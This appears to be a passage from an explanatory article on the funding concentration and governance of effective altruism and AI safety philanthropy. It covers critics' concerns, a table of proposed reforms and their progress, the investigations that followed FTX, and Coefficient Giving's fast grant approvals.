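Their reply about criticism is stronger. In 2022 organisers on the EA Forum offered $100,000 in prizes for essays criticising the movement, and one entry warned about the movement's dependence on Bankman-Fried shortly before FTX collapsed. David Thorstad developed many of his objections to longtermism at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which Open Philanthropy helped fund. Donors have paid for serious attacks on their own assumptions. But, as Elmore complains, it may be harder to get money for a campaign against companies in which donors or their friends have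 a stake.

Other policy fields also depend on philanthropy. Coefficient Giving estimates that climate philanthropy came to $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024. But this comparison addresses only part of the criticism, because critics object more to the concentration of AI safety's funding than to its amount.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that philanthropy should support causes with a strong ethical case but no majority or market behind them. He gave global health as an example and said Redwood would not exist without donations. Governments have AI safety institutes, but he thinks they have struggled to keep staff. He also denied that Coefficient was "the Anthropic Foundation".

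Berger's argument works well for bednets or research on animal welfare, because paying for them does not force anyone else to do anything. It is weaker when a donor pays people to shape laws, which bind everyone. Legislators still have to pass those laws, but they may hear mostly from advisers whom one side can afford to employ.

Some of the reforms that critics wanted have happened:

| Proposed reform | Progress |
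|---|---|
| More varied funding | Partial: there are more large funders, but Coefficient still expects to provide over half the money |
| More independent organisations | Substantial: Effective Ventures decided in 2023 to turn its projects into separate organisations |
| An investigation of the movement's links with FTX | Partial: Effective Ventures hired a law firm, which found no evidence that its staff had known of the fraud |
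| Protection for people who raise concerns | Limited: a small group of members published advice on whistleblowing and on running boards |
| Wider control over grants | Limited: some smaller funds let several independent people recommend grants |

Britain's charity regulator also investigated Effective Ventures and found that its trustees had taken proper steps to protect its funds. Neither investigation covered the whole movement. Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from the board of Effective Ventures' American charity over its response to FTX, called in 2024 for a fuller public inquiry.

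Critics have made the least progress on who decides. Forum users now vote each year on how to divide a small donation fund. Manifund lets independent grantmakers make their own choices in public, but it gave only about $6 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving has reduced the number of approvals a grant needs, and a typical grant now requires active agreement from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. It approved $10 million for a new institute of mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation, and says it has to work this fast because transformative AI may arrive within the next few years.
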